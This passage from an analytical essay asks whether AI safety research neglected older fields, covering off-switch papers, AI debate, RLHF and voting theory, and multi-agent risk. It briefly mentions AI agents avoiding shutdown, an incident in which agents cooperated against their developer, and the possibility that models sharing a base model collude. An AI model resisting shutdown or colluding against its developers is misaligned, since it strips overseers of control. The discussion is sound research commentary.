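None of the three safety papers cites research on control theory or human factors. Soares and colleagues list eight references. One is Bird and Layzell's paper on an evolved radio, so they credited evolutionary computation a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list 13, including work on incentives by Kerr and others and a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments". They name the theorem on the value of information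 without citing a source, though they cite Russell's own textbook, which explains the idea. Their game builds on an earlier paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which opens with Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine.

Orseau and Armstrong mostly cite work on reinforcement learning. Their omission is the hardest to excuse, because they describe a robot working "under human supervision" and cite nothing on how people supervise machines. Later researchers can easily start from the safety literature too. For example, *ShutdownMod* cites eight works, the earliest from 2008, to support the claim that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal.

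Researchers outside the safety community have recently urged it to borrow more. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption, which they attribute to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others, that AI is so alien that safety concepts "must be reinvented from scratch". They write from the perspective of system safety engineering, in which engineers look for hazards (conditions that can lead to an accident) in the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified. Boeing, for example, argued that a subsystem's record in a military tanker showed it would be safe in the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

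On this view, an off-switch is one component of a larger system, and it prevents harm only if someone is watching, understands what they see, and works for an organisation that wants them to press it. The safety papers discuss little of this, so the criticism is fair within its scope. But Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, so they do not address the problem Soares and colleagues pose. They recommend assuming that the people in a system generally act in good faith, while corrigibility researchers ask what to do about a machine that may not.

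Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, want to define properties such as stability and robustness for AI systems in general. They explain why control theory's methods do not transfer directly. Control engineers usually have explicit equations for the system they are controlling, whereas a neural network's behaviour is implicit in numbers it has learned from data. Engineers also define stability for systems that change over time, but most AI systems have been fixed mappings from inputs to outputs.

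Some methods have already passed from one field to the other, including the predictive safety filter, a program that checks a learning system's proposed action against a model of the plant and alters the action if it could lead to danger. The filter resembles the person in the off-switch game but can respond much faster, which would partly address Wiener's worry about slow human supervisors. But it needs a usable model of the plant, and Ullrich and colleagues count the filter among the methods that work only for some AI systems.

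## Debate, human feedback and the theories of argument and voting

In the off-switch game, the person could judge an action once the robot proposed it. Safety researchers also study tasks too difficult for people to judge unaided, and questions on which people disagree. *Alignment Gaps* criticizes work in both areas. It argues that the proposal to make AI systems debate each other ignored two decades of research on formal argumentation, and that researchers who train systems on human feedback had made too little use of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences.

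### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge in a zero-sum game. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most useful true information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

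In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, weather and much else, but the judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters consider decisive. A debater who abandons it, for instance by proposing Hawaii, should lose.

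Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question $q$. If Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, Alice can win exactly when

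$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

that is, when she has a statement that survives every possible reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that seven of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime, when only six are. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, so she must lie about at least one half. If she claims three primes from 8 to 15, where there are only two, Bob points to that half and Alice has to split her count again. After four rounds her lie concerns a single number, say 15, and the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. For the numbers below a trillion, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

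Complexity theorists had known since the 1970s that alternating formulas of this kind capture PSPACE, and Irving and colleagues cite a textbook for the theorem. They also call it only an analogy, since it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no errors.

In their one experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. Debate raised this to 88.9% when the second program had to name its wrong digit in advance, and to 74.4% when it could switch digits during the debate.

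### Moves, commitments and protocols

By 2018 researchers had been studying rule-governed argument for decades. The philosopher Charles Hamblin described dialogues as games with explicit rules in 1970, and computer scientists later designed such games for software agents. A dialogue game specifies the *moves* a speaker can make, such as claiming something, asking why, giving a reason, conceding or retracting. Each speaker has a list of *commitments*, the statements they have made or conceded. A *protocol* determines who may move and which replies are legal, and a winning criterion decides the outcome.

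Suppose Bob claims that the traveller should go to Bali. This commits him, so if Alice asks why, the protocol may require him to give a reason or retract. When she raises the issue of the passport, he has to answer her or give up. If he then brings up the expedited service and the protocol allows her no reply, he wins.

Many computer scientists combined these games with a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, which leaves out the content of arguments and represents only which arguments attack which others. In the Bali example, the point about the expedited service attacks the passport objection, which attacks the case for Bali. Nothing attacks the point about the service, so it is accepted, the objection is rejected, and the case for Bali is accepted.

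None of the 33 works that Irving and colleagues cite is about formal argumentation. Seven concern the psychology of belief and reasoning, and the source on competitive debating is a radio programme. *Alignment Gaps* is therefore right that they did not credit the older field. That field was also first to develop formal rules for debates between machines, and Irving and colleagues arrived at some similar rules themselves. Their requirement that the liar name its digit in advance is a rule about commitments, and it raised the judge's accuracy by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and by 25.5 with four. Their rule against switching arguments strictly limits retraction, which many dialogue games allow. The older research could have suggested other rules to test.

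### A judge who knows less than the debaters

The older theory is less helpful on whether a weaker judge will reach the truth. Suppose Bob is wrong and an expedited passport takes six weeks. If Alice doesn't know this, nothing attacks his point, and the case for Bali still survives in Dung's theory. The theory determines which of the available arguments stand. Researchers proved for some dialogue games that the outcome matches what follows from the speakers' combined information. But that information may be false, and the proofs assume that someone applies the rules correctly. Irving and colleagues worried about human judges who may not understand the arguments, or who may favour a conclusion because they already believe it.

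Some economists had come closer to the question Irving and colleagues asked. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision-maker can rely on better-informed people with their own interests. They found that competition between such people can bring out the truth even if the decision-maker is unsophisticated. They assumed that the informed people could withhold facts but not misstate them, much as the debaters in the digit experiment could choose which pixels to show but not alter them. In 2001 Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein looked for the best rules of debate when a listener can take in only some of the evidence. Irving and colleagues cite neither paper.

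*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) made the question more precise by modeling debates as games and defining *debate error* as the gap between a debate's outcome and the true answer. *Alignment Gaps* points to two papers that restate AI debate in terms of formal argumentation, but does not name any result from them about when a judge will be right.

Experiments with people provide more direct evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a text to which the judges had only limited access, and the judges could still identify the truth. They gave probabilities instead of a verdict, so a judge confused by a debate could report being unsure instead of having to guess. A theory of which arguments survive counterarguments would not have predicted how well these judges did. Safety researchers may have missed some ideas for protocols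 by neglecting formal argumentation, but there is little sign that it would have answered their main question.

### How comparisons become scores

Social choice theory has told researchers more about the method it was supposed to improve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model against a reward model like those that Gao and colleagues studied, which learns from the choices that people (annotators) make between pairs of answers. Developers usually assume that each answer $a$ has a score $u(a)$ and that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

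$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, although annotators may disagree because they want different things.

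Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. In an election, the Borda rule gives each candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, which produces the same order. The proof rests on a property of the best fit. Without the small penalty on large scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues allow for, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

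$$\sum_{c\ne a}P_{\text{model}}(a\succ c)=\sum_{c\ne a}P_{\text{annotators}}(a\succ c)$$

An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too. The theorem requires a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only approximately.

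### When the majority's favourite loses

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, every 100 annotators give B 145 points, A 110 and C 45. B wins, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the same preferences also ranks B first, with scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

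| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 55% | 37% |
| A is better than C | 55% | 73% |
| B is better than C | 100% | 82% |

The model correctly predicts every answer's average win rate. For instance, A wins 55% of its comparisons in both the data and the predictions. But the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A.

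B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 45% of annotators rank A last. The Borda rule favours compromises, though Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note the classic criticism that it can favour bland ones. What should concern a developer is how easily the winner changes:

- Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45, so the result depends on an answer that almost nobody wants.
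- If A's supporters insincerely rank C above B, A gets 110 points, C 100 and B 90. Annotators can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences.
- Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training, treating the minority as noise. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which counts the contests an answer wins. A wins both of its contests and comes first.

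Social choice theorists had studied these effects in elections for decades. Their findings apply to reward models almost unchanged because the training method is a way of counting votes. A person judging a debate, by contrast, is not applying Dung's theory, so results about that theory do not transfer in the same way.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The grant matters a lot to the few who need it, but most applicants' comparisons would favor leaving it out. The researchers prove that no learning method can always rank answers by their average benefit from such comparisons alone.

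Their analysis also led them to develop reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. They trained these models on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One of the new models, which judged answers by the low end of their range, did so 13.4% of the time. It judged helpfulness correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

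### A theorem with several discoverers

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the Borda result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and three co-authors published a theorem very similar to the one about RLHF in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare*.

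Siththaranjan and colleagues credit a similar result from 2014 but not the 2009 article. They brought social choice theory into RLHF, but restated a theorem that a social choice journal had already published. Their contribution was to apply it to annotators whose differences are not in the reward model's input. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) credits both.

Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems on pairwise comparisons in 2017, so developers could have known six years sooner which voting rule they were approximating. Nobody has shown that this delay made a deployed system worse.

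### Voting theory after 2023

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, urged developers to use the older theory of social choice and avoid "reinventing the wheel". The group included Stuart Russell and specialists in voting. They observed that few researchers had connected computational social choice to the alignment of modern AI systems, which supports the complaint in *Alignment Gaps*. One exception was Mahendra Prasad, who had written about social choice and value alignment for a 2018 book on AI safety.

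Developers who borrow from voting theory still have to choose a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which C wins under the Borda count, A under instant-runoff voting, and B under a third standard method. Developers also have to decide whose preferences to collect.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues tested reward learning against *axioms*, conditions that a reasonable voting rule should satisfy. One axiom is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should rank higher. The Borda rule satisfies this axiom, but Ge and colleagues proved that standard training can violate it when the reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. Ordinary elections do not raise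 this problem, because a candidate's score need not depend on features shared with other candidates. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies the axiom. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates such axioms less often than standard training does.

While Ge and colleagues were working on their paper, between September 2023 and May 2024, several other groups independently published work connecting social choice with RLHF, so the complaint in *Alignment Gaps* was already becoming outdated when it appeared.

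Language models also make an old problem with the Borda rule more pressing, because they can produce many versions of the same answer. In the example above, every extra paraphrase of C would raise B's average further while leaving A's at 55%. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, though someone has to decide what counts as near.

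Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't give each answer a single score. It trains a system whose answers people prefer to any other system's at least half the time. For a single question with a fixed set of answers, the ideal result is a *maximal lottery*, a voting method that Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. It chooses A in the three-answer example and picks at random among several answers when majority preferences form a cycle. Paul Gölz and others proved that if each annotator makes one comparison and chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, no method has a substantially better worst-case guarantee for people's average welfare than Nash learning. The guarantee for standard RLHF is weaker.

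These theorems show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in deployed systems. Most also concern the reward model or an idealised system. Halpern and colleagues caution that a reward model that satisfies the axioms may not produce a language model that does, because a small error in the scores can grow when developers optimise hard against them.

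## Cooperative AI and multi-agent systems research

The Ericsson employee exempted one preprint from his complaint about missing citations, a 2020 research agenda on cooperative AI, the study of how AI can help people and machines cooperate. The agenda had plenty of earlier work to cite from multi-agent systems research, the branch of computer science that studies interacting autonomous programs. That field goes back to the 1980s and has had its own conferences since the 1990s.

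### What multi-agent researchers had built

In multi-agent systems research, an agent is a program that acts without step-by-step human control, responds to changes, pursues goals and deals with other agents. The best-known design is the belief–desire–intention (BDI) agent, which researchers adapted in the 1990s from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. The program stores its beliefs about the world, its desires (what it would like to bring about) and its intentions (the desires it has committed to) as separate data. Botti (2025) explains in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that a BDI agent keeps an intention until the agent achieves it, finds it impossible or replaces it with something more important. A programmer can read the stored intention to see what the agent is trying to do.

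Other tools govern how agents deal with one another. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first awards a contract to the best bidder. Message languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL label each message with its purpose, such as informing or requesting. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to avoid a visitor and needs to know when the visitor will arrive. That person's software assistant asks the host's assistant, which should look up the time without asking the visitor, since asking would reveal who wanted to know. If each kind of request has its own message type, the host's assistant can tell which kind it has received.

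Negotiation protocols regulate offers much as dialogue games regulate arguments. Electronic institutions give each agent a role and accept only the moves that role allows. For example, an auction program rejects bids from unregistered bidders. Norms are looser because an agent can break them, sometimes for good reason. Dignum and Dignum give the example of a man who speeds to get his partner to hospital before she gives birth.

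### An auction that rewards honest quotes

Mechanism design starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. Suppose three agents quote costs of 4, 6 and 9 for delivering a package. The agent with the lowest quote wins, and the buyer pays it 6, the second-lowest quote. If its true cost is 4, it makes a profit of 2.

The winner can't gain by misstating its cost. Any quote below 6 still brings in 6, and any quote above 6 loses the job. The second agent can't gain either, because it would have to quote less than 4 to win, and the buyer would then pay it 4 for work that costs it 6. In general, if an agent's cost is $c$, its quote is $b$ and the lowest rival quote is $m$, its profit is

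$$\begin{cases} m-c & \text{if } b<m\\ 0 & \text{if } b>m\end{cases}$$

An agent's quote affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. The agent wants to win when $m$ is above $c$ and to lose when $m$ is below $c$, and quoting $b=c$ achieves both whatever the others quote. If the buyer paid each winner its own quote, the cheapest agent would have a reason to guess the second-lowest quote and ask for slightly less, such as 5.99.

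This argument assumes that each agent knows its own cost, cares only about its own profit and acts alone. If the second agent agreed to quote 9, the buyer would have to pay the winner 9, and the two agents could share the extra 3. It also assumes that the buyer follows the rules rather than inventing a rival quote of 4.01, and that the winner delivers.

Bidders can price jobs separately only if the cost of one job doesn't depend on who wins the others. Dignum and Dignum describe an auction in which trucks bid for packages and each truck's cost depends on the route it has already planned. Suppose a truck can deliver either of two packages to the same street for 5, or both for 6. It can't set an accurate price for one until it knows whether it will win the other. Multi-agent researchers developed auctions for bundles of items to handle such cases.

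### The cooperative AI agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field that would study how agents can find ways to improve their joint welfare. It named four capabilities that cooperation needs and illustrated them with self-driving cars. A car needs *understanding* to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and *communication* to warn the cars behind it of debris. It needs *commitment* when another driver will make room only if the car promises to keep moving across the lanes. *Institutions*, such as congestion charges, can improve traffic for everyone.

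Commitment can matter even when agents understand each other perfectly. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if one player can commit to cooperating exactly when the other does, the other must choose between 3 and 1, and so cooperates.

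Dafoe and colleagues call such problems "horizontal" because they involve several parties whose wishes all count. They contrast these with "vertical" problems between a person and a machine meant to serve that person, which include most of alignment. Their agenda takes the agents' basic preferences as given and largely sets alignment aside, so it lies at the edge of AI safety research.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" reviews prior work from computer simulations in the 1970s and 1980s, through research on auctions, disaster response and automated negotiation, to agents that learn to cooperate. It credits Sarit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study agents whose interests partly conflict, and acknowledges that her way of organising the subject recurs in the paper. It notes that a 2005 review of learning agents mostly covered agents with identical interests. It argues that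 the field needs new work because progress had been slow in some areas, researchers had long said that open systems need agents that can learn, and machine learning had recently improved a great deal.

Dafoe and colleagues supported their claim that machine-learning researchers had concentrated on games in which cooperation is impossible with citation counts. They sorted multi-agent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then counted how often other papers cited each kind. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent papers. Keywords are only a rough guide to a paper's subject.

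The agenda therefore gives earlier work adequate credit. Good citation requires more than a long bibliography, and the agenda also explains which ideas are old, what Dafoe and colleagues think the older work lacks and what they want to add. They return to older research when they discuss negotiation, decentralised decisions and bargaining, where they cite Smith's 1980 work. The review is weaker where it groups many references together, as when it cites six after the words "markets, trading and auctions" without saying what any of them found.

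The agenda is less useful as evidence about safety researchers' citation habits, because Dafoe and colleagues were largely citing their own field. They write that their review leans heavily towards multi-agent research because most of them have a background in it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shifts the focus from the benefits of cooperation to how groups of AI agents can cause harm. It distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

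| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together | Two cars follow different rules about which side to drive on |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Several users exhaust a shared natural resource |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Two bidders in the delivery auction agree on their quotes |

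Even perfectly aligned agents could come into conflict if they serve people with opposed interests. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating, but warn that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse. They also describe seven risk factors, including private information and networks in which a small change alters the behaviour of the whole group. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents cooperated against their developer's wishes.

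To illustrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. A third model described the traffic scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Older theory would have predicted this result, because the researchers had trained the two models on incompatible conventions. The experiment still shows that training each model sensibly for its own country can make the pair much worse at coordinating.

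Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied coordination for decades, and for remedies they cite work such as a 1992 paper by Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz on designing conventions for artificial agents. They name David Manheim's 2019 paper on multi-agent failures as the most similar to theirs and explain how their approach differs. They also claim that the risks they describe have been "systematically underappreciated and understudied". That would be too strong for multi-agent failures in general, and they cite a 2006 paper on unexpected failures in computer systems with many interacting parts. The claim is more reasonable for the advanced AI agents they focus on.

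The report's 44 authors also include people from the older fields, such as Michael Wellman and David Parkes, who have long worked on markets and mechanisms for software agents. Other authors include Gillian Hadfield, who helped bring contract theory to AI safety, and Joel Lehman, who helped collect the anecdotes about digital evolution.

### Complaints about "agentic AI"

In 2025 several multi-agent researchers complained that people building agents from language models were ignoring their field. Botti objects to the terms "agentic AI" and "multiagentic", which he regards as new labels for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. He cites an IBM article that illustrates agentic AI with a smart home, where one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances, which he considers an ordinary multi-agent system.

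La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. They argue that developers train language models alone instead of with other agents, design environments only for language models, rely on ordinary language for coordination, and claim emergent group behaviour without measuring it. They examined more than 60 papers on emergent behaviour, and only a few defined clear measures. They also found 22 works that explicitly modelled or discussed agents working at their own pace instead of taking turns or running in lockstep. For comparison, they mention a list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents, but they did not report checking every paper on it, so the two numbers do not give a reliable rate.

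They cite older work themselves but get one source wrong. They cite the philosopher J. L. Austin for a distinction between kinds of utterance and classify a warning as a "perlocutionary" act. For Austin, warning someone is an illocutionary act, something one does in speaking, and "perlocutionary" refers to the effect on the listener, such as alarm.

The complaints come from people with a stake in the older field's reputation, and they are not independent of one another. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, take the charge of reinventing the wheel from Botti and from La Malfa and colleagues. Dignum and Dignum partly blame their own community, which they say "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". La Malfa and colleagues did reach the people they were criticising, by publishing in the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning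 conference. Some newer papers on agents do cite the older research. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a 1995 paper on BDI agents, and *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) cites Smith's contract net.

These complaints are mainly about the engineering of language-model agents, not AI safety research. La Malfa and colleagues criticise frameworks from large companies, and Botti criticises the vocabulary of industry. Even if the complaints are all correct, they do not show that safety researchers neglected the same literature, which the two main documents on cooperation and multi-agent risk cite at length. The complaints suggest that neglect of older fields is common across machine learning, so the safety community's own habits may not fully explain such neglect. They also give safety researchers a practical reason to know the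 older tools, since the agents they test may come from developers who left those tools out.

### Old tools for opaque agents

Classic agents had beliefs and goals that a programmer could inspect, whereas a language model's knowledge is spread across billions of learned numbers, and people usually instruct it in ordinary language. The tools that carry over best are those that control what happens between agents, because they don't require inspecting an agent's internals. An electronic institution can reject an illegal bid whether it came from a hand-written program or a language model. The contract net can also distribute tasks among language models, and *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on how such agents can outsource work to one another, cites contract net research.

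The guarantees carry over less well than the rules. If the cheapest agent in the delivery auction misjudges its cost as 7, the second agent wins, the buyer pays 7 instead of 6, and the delivery uses 2 more in resources than necessary. The auction fails to find the cheapest supplier even though every agent bid honestly. It also becomes less safe to assume that agents act alone. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may reason about one another more easily, which would help them coordinate and could presumably help them collude.

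Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent designs are harder to apply to language models. Bădică and colleagues point out that a programmer can add a fact to a traditional knowledge base and rely on the program to keep it. A language model given the fact in a prompt may use it during that conversation, but its weights do not change. A developer could store beliefs and intentions in a separate file, but the model might not act on them.

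Message languages from multi-agent systems research apply only partly to language models. A developer can require models to use fixed message types but cannot easily verify that they use them with the defined meanings. In FIPA's standard, for example, an agent that informs another of something must believe it. Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that outsiders cannot check this even for conventional agents.

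Labelled messages might still prevent some confusion. La Malfa and colleagues cite CAMEL, a system in which two language models work on a task by talking to each other. Its developers found that the models sometimes swapped roles or got stuck exchanging messages endlessly. La Malfa and colleagues blame reliance on ordinary language for such failures. They also report the opposing view that a central program directing the agents is enough for most practical tasks, and that better memory and fewer errors will solve much of the rest. They did not test their explanation by running the same models with a structured protocol, so it is unclear how much harm the neglect has done.

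The critics propose to address opacity by combining the two kinds of agent. Botti suggests a BDI agent that uses a language model to make plans, because traditional agents could draw only on a fixed library of plans. La Malfa and colleagues propose using a language model to turn a vague request into a precise specification, then a formal planner to find a plan guaranteed to meet it. The plan could still be wrong if the model misunderstood the request, because the guarantee covers only the specification.

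Dignum and Dignum would start with a traditional agent that lets a language model handle particular steps and checks each result. In their example, a language model books a conference trip correctly once, but the next time it chooses a return flight on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale. A traditional agent that stored the goal of attending every session could reject that booking. If the user forgot to mention the last session, the agent would not catch the mistake. Dignum and Dignum acknowledge that traditional agents have always had this weakness.

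## Defences of the field, and when calling a risk old misleads

Most of the complaints so far came from people who knew an older field well. Safety researchers and their readers have replied to several of these complaints. Some replies excuse a missing citation, and others deny that the old and new ideas are the same.

### Reframing and loose resemblance

One commenter on Casper's post rejected most of his charge, saying that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it. Casper replied that he knew of no good argument for isolation, renaming or reinvention, and asked to hear one.

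"The Off-Switch Game" would have served as an example. In it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a known theorem about the value of information to give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Few readers of a decision analysis textbook would have thought of that use.

Casper worried that new names, such as "superposition" alongside "entanglement", cut groups of researchers off from each other. The value of reframing an idea is a good reason to use new words, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the old ones. An author can reframe an idea and also say where it came from, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did when they named the older theorem.

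Another reader objected to Casper's comparison of mechanistic interpretability with *program synthesis*, in which a computer writes a program from a description or from examples of what it should do. Casper had argued that explaining a network requires finding a program that matches it, which is much the same task. Since program synthesis is very hard, he expected interpretability by hand to stay limited to simple cases and recommended automated methods. The reader found this "far from obvious" and thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word for the connection. The reader also argued that work on toy problems has often led to theories that solved real ones. Casper replied that toy problems in this area are fundamentally easier, because a person can write the program for them, and that six years of research on circuits had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering.

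A small example supports the reader's point about the choice of word. Suppose a network turns 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9. A program that multiplies each number by itself would fit these examples, as would one that adds up odd numbers (1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5). Someone who just wanted a program for squaring could use either, but an interpretability researcher has to find out which one the network runs, if it runs either. Casper also compared the work to translating between programming languages, which is a closer match because a translator also starts from an existing program. Interpretability researchers may have neglected the older fields' methods for proposing explanations and their long experience of how hard that is, but they did not reinvent them.

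### How far a paper has to look

The commenter who compared the older fields with research on mice also thought that a paper on deep neural networks need not cover the interpretability of decision trees, but found papers on learning people's values a harder case. These papers propose solutions to a problem, so they should compare them with earlier attempts that would help readers judge them. Those attempts rarely include every theory of how people choose.

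The Ericsson employee had asked only for a quick search under similar keywords, and some of the papers in the earlier cases don't meet even that standard. Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe, and a search for that word would have led them to years of NLP research on what probes can show. Orseau and Armstrong wrote about a robot "under human supervision", a phrase close to the name of an existing research field.

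A keyword search helps much less when the two fields use different words. Someone who searched for "goal misgeneralization" in 2021 is unlikely to have found de Haan and colleagues' work on "causal confusion", and someone who searched for "off-switch" would not have found Bainbridge's work. Researchers would already have had to know the older field to choose the right keyword, so asking a specialist would have worked better. A safety researcher who searched and found nothing has a reasonable excuse, though readers can rarely tell from a paper whether anyone searched.

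### Rediscovery in the history of science

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton described rediscovery as ordinary. He used the term "multiples" for discoveries that several people make independently, even years apart. The essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim, from a 1961 article, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery that only one person ever makes is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Cavendish. After Cavendish's death, many of his discoveries remained unknown until other scientists made them again.

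If Merton is right, a safety researcher who repeats an older result has probably done nothing unusual. He also thought that duplicated effort can be worthwhile. If each group working on a hard problem has a 30% chance of solving it within ten years, at least one of three independent groups will solve it 66% of the time, and at least one of ten groups 97% of the time. An eleventh group adds less than one percentage point. Merton thought sociologists should try to work out how much redundancy is best. He allowed that duplication may well be wasteful for routine problems.

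Repeating a published result can also help, because scientists often overlook a discovery the first time. A second publication gives them another chance to notice it and is some evidence that it is true, although people have also made the same mistake independently. One example is the theorem linking human feedback to the Borda count. A very similar result had been in print for years before Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to reward models.

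Merton's own subject shows the limits of this defence. He found that scholars, including Engels and Einstein, had been rediscovering the idea of multiples for at least a century and a half. Yet the idea had hardly developed, as though it were "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". Saphra and Wiegreffe made a similar complaint about interpretability researchers who repeat old debates over probes. Rediscovery is most useful when the second discoverer goes further than the first, which is easier for someone who knows the earlier work.

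Merton also did not think that scientists who complain about credit are merely vain. He observed that few scientists stay calm when they learn that their work is "only" a rediscovery, and that those who claim not to care often do. A book about the surgeon W. S. Halsted quotes a description of him as "indifferent to matters of priority", but about twenty pages later it prints a letter in which he claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work by about six years.

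### Are repeated discoveries common in AI?

Merton had only 264 cases, collected by hand. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They used a disruption index,

$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite an article but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. For example, if 100 later papers cite just the article, 20 cite both and 180 cite just its references, $D$ is 80/300, or about 0.27. A high value suggests that the article has displaced the work it built on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 articles with at least 100 citations and a $D$ above 0.2, and treated those that displaced the same reference as multiples. One of their pairs is Church and Turing, who both built on Gödel's work, and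 whose two accounts of computation Casper had used as his example of fruitful duplication.

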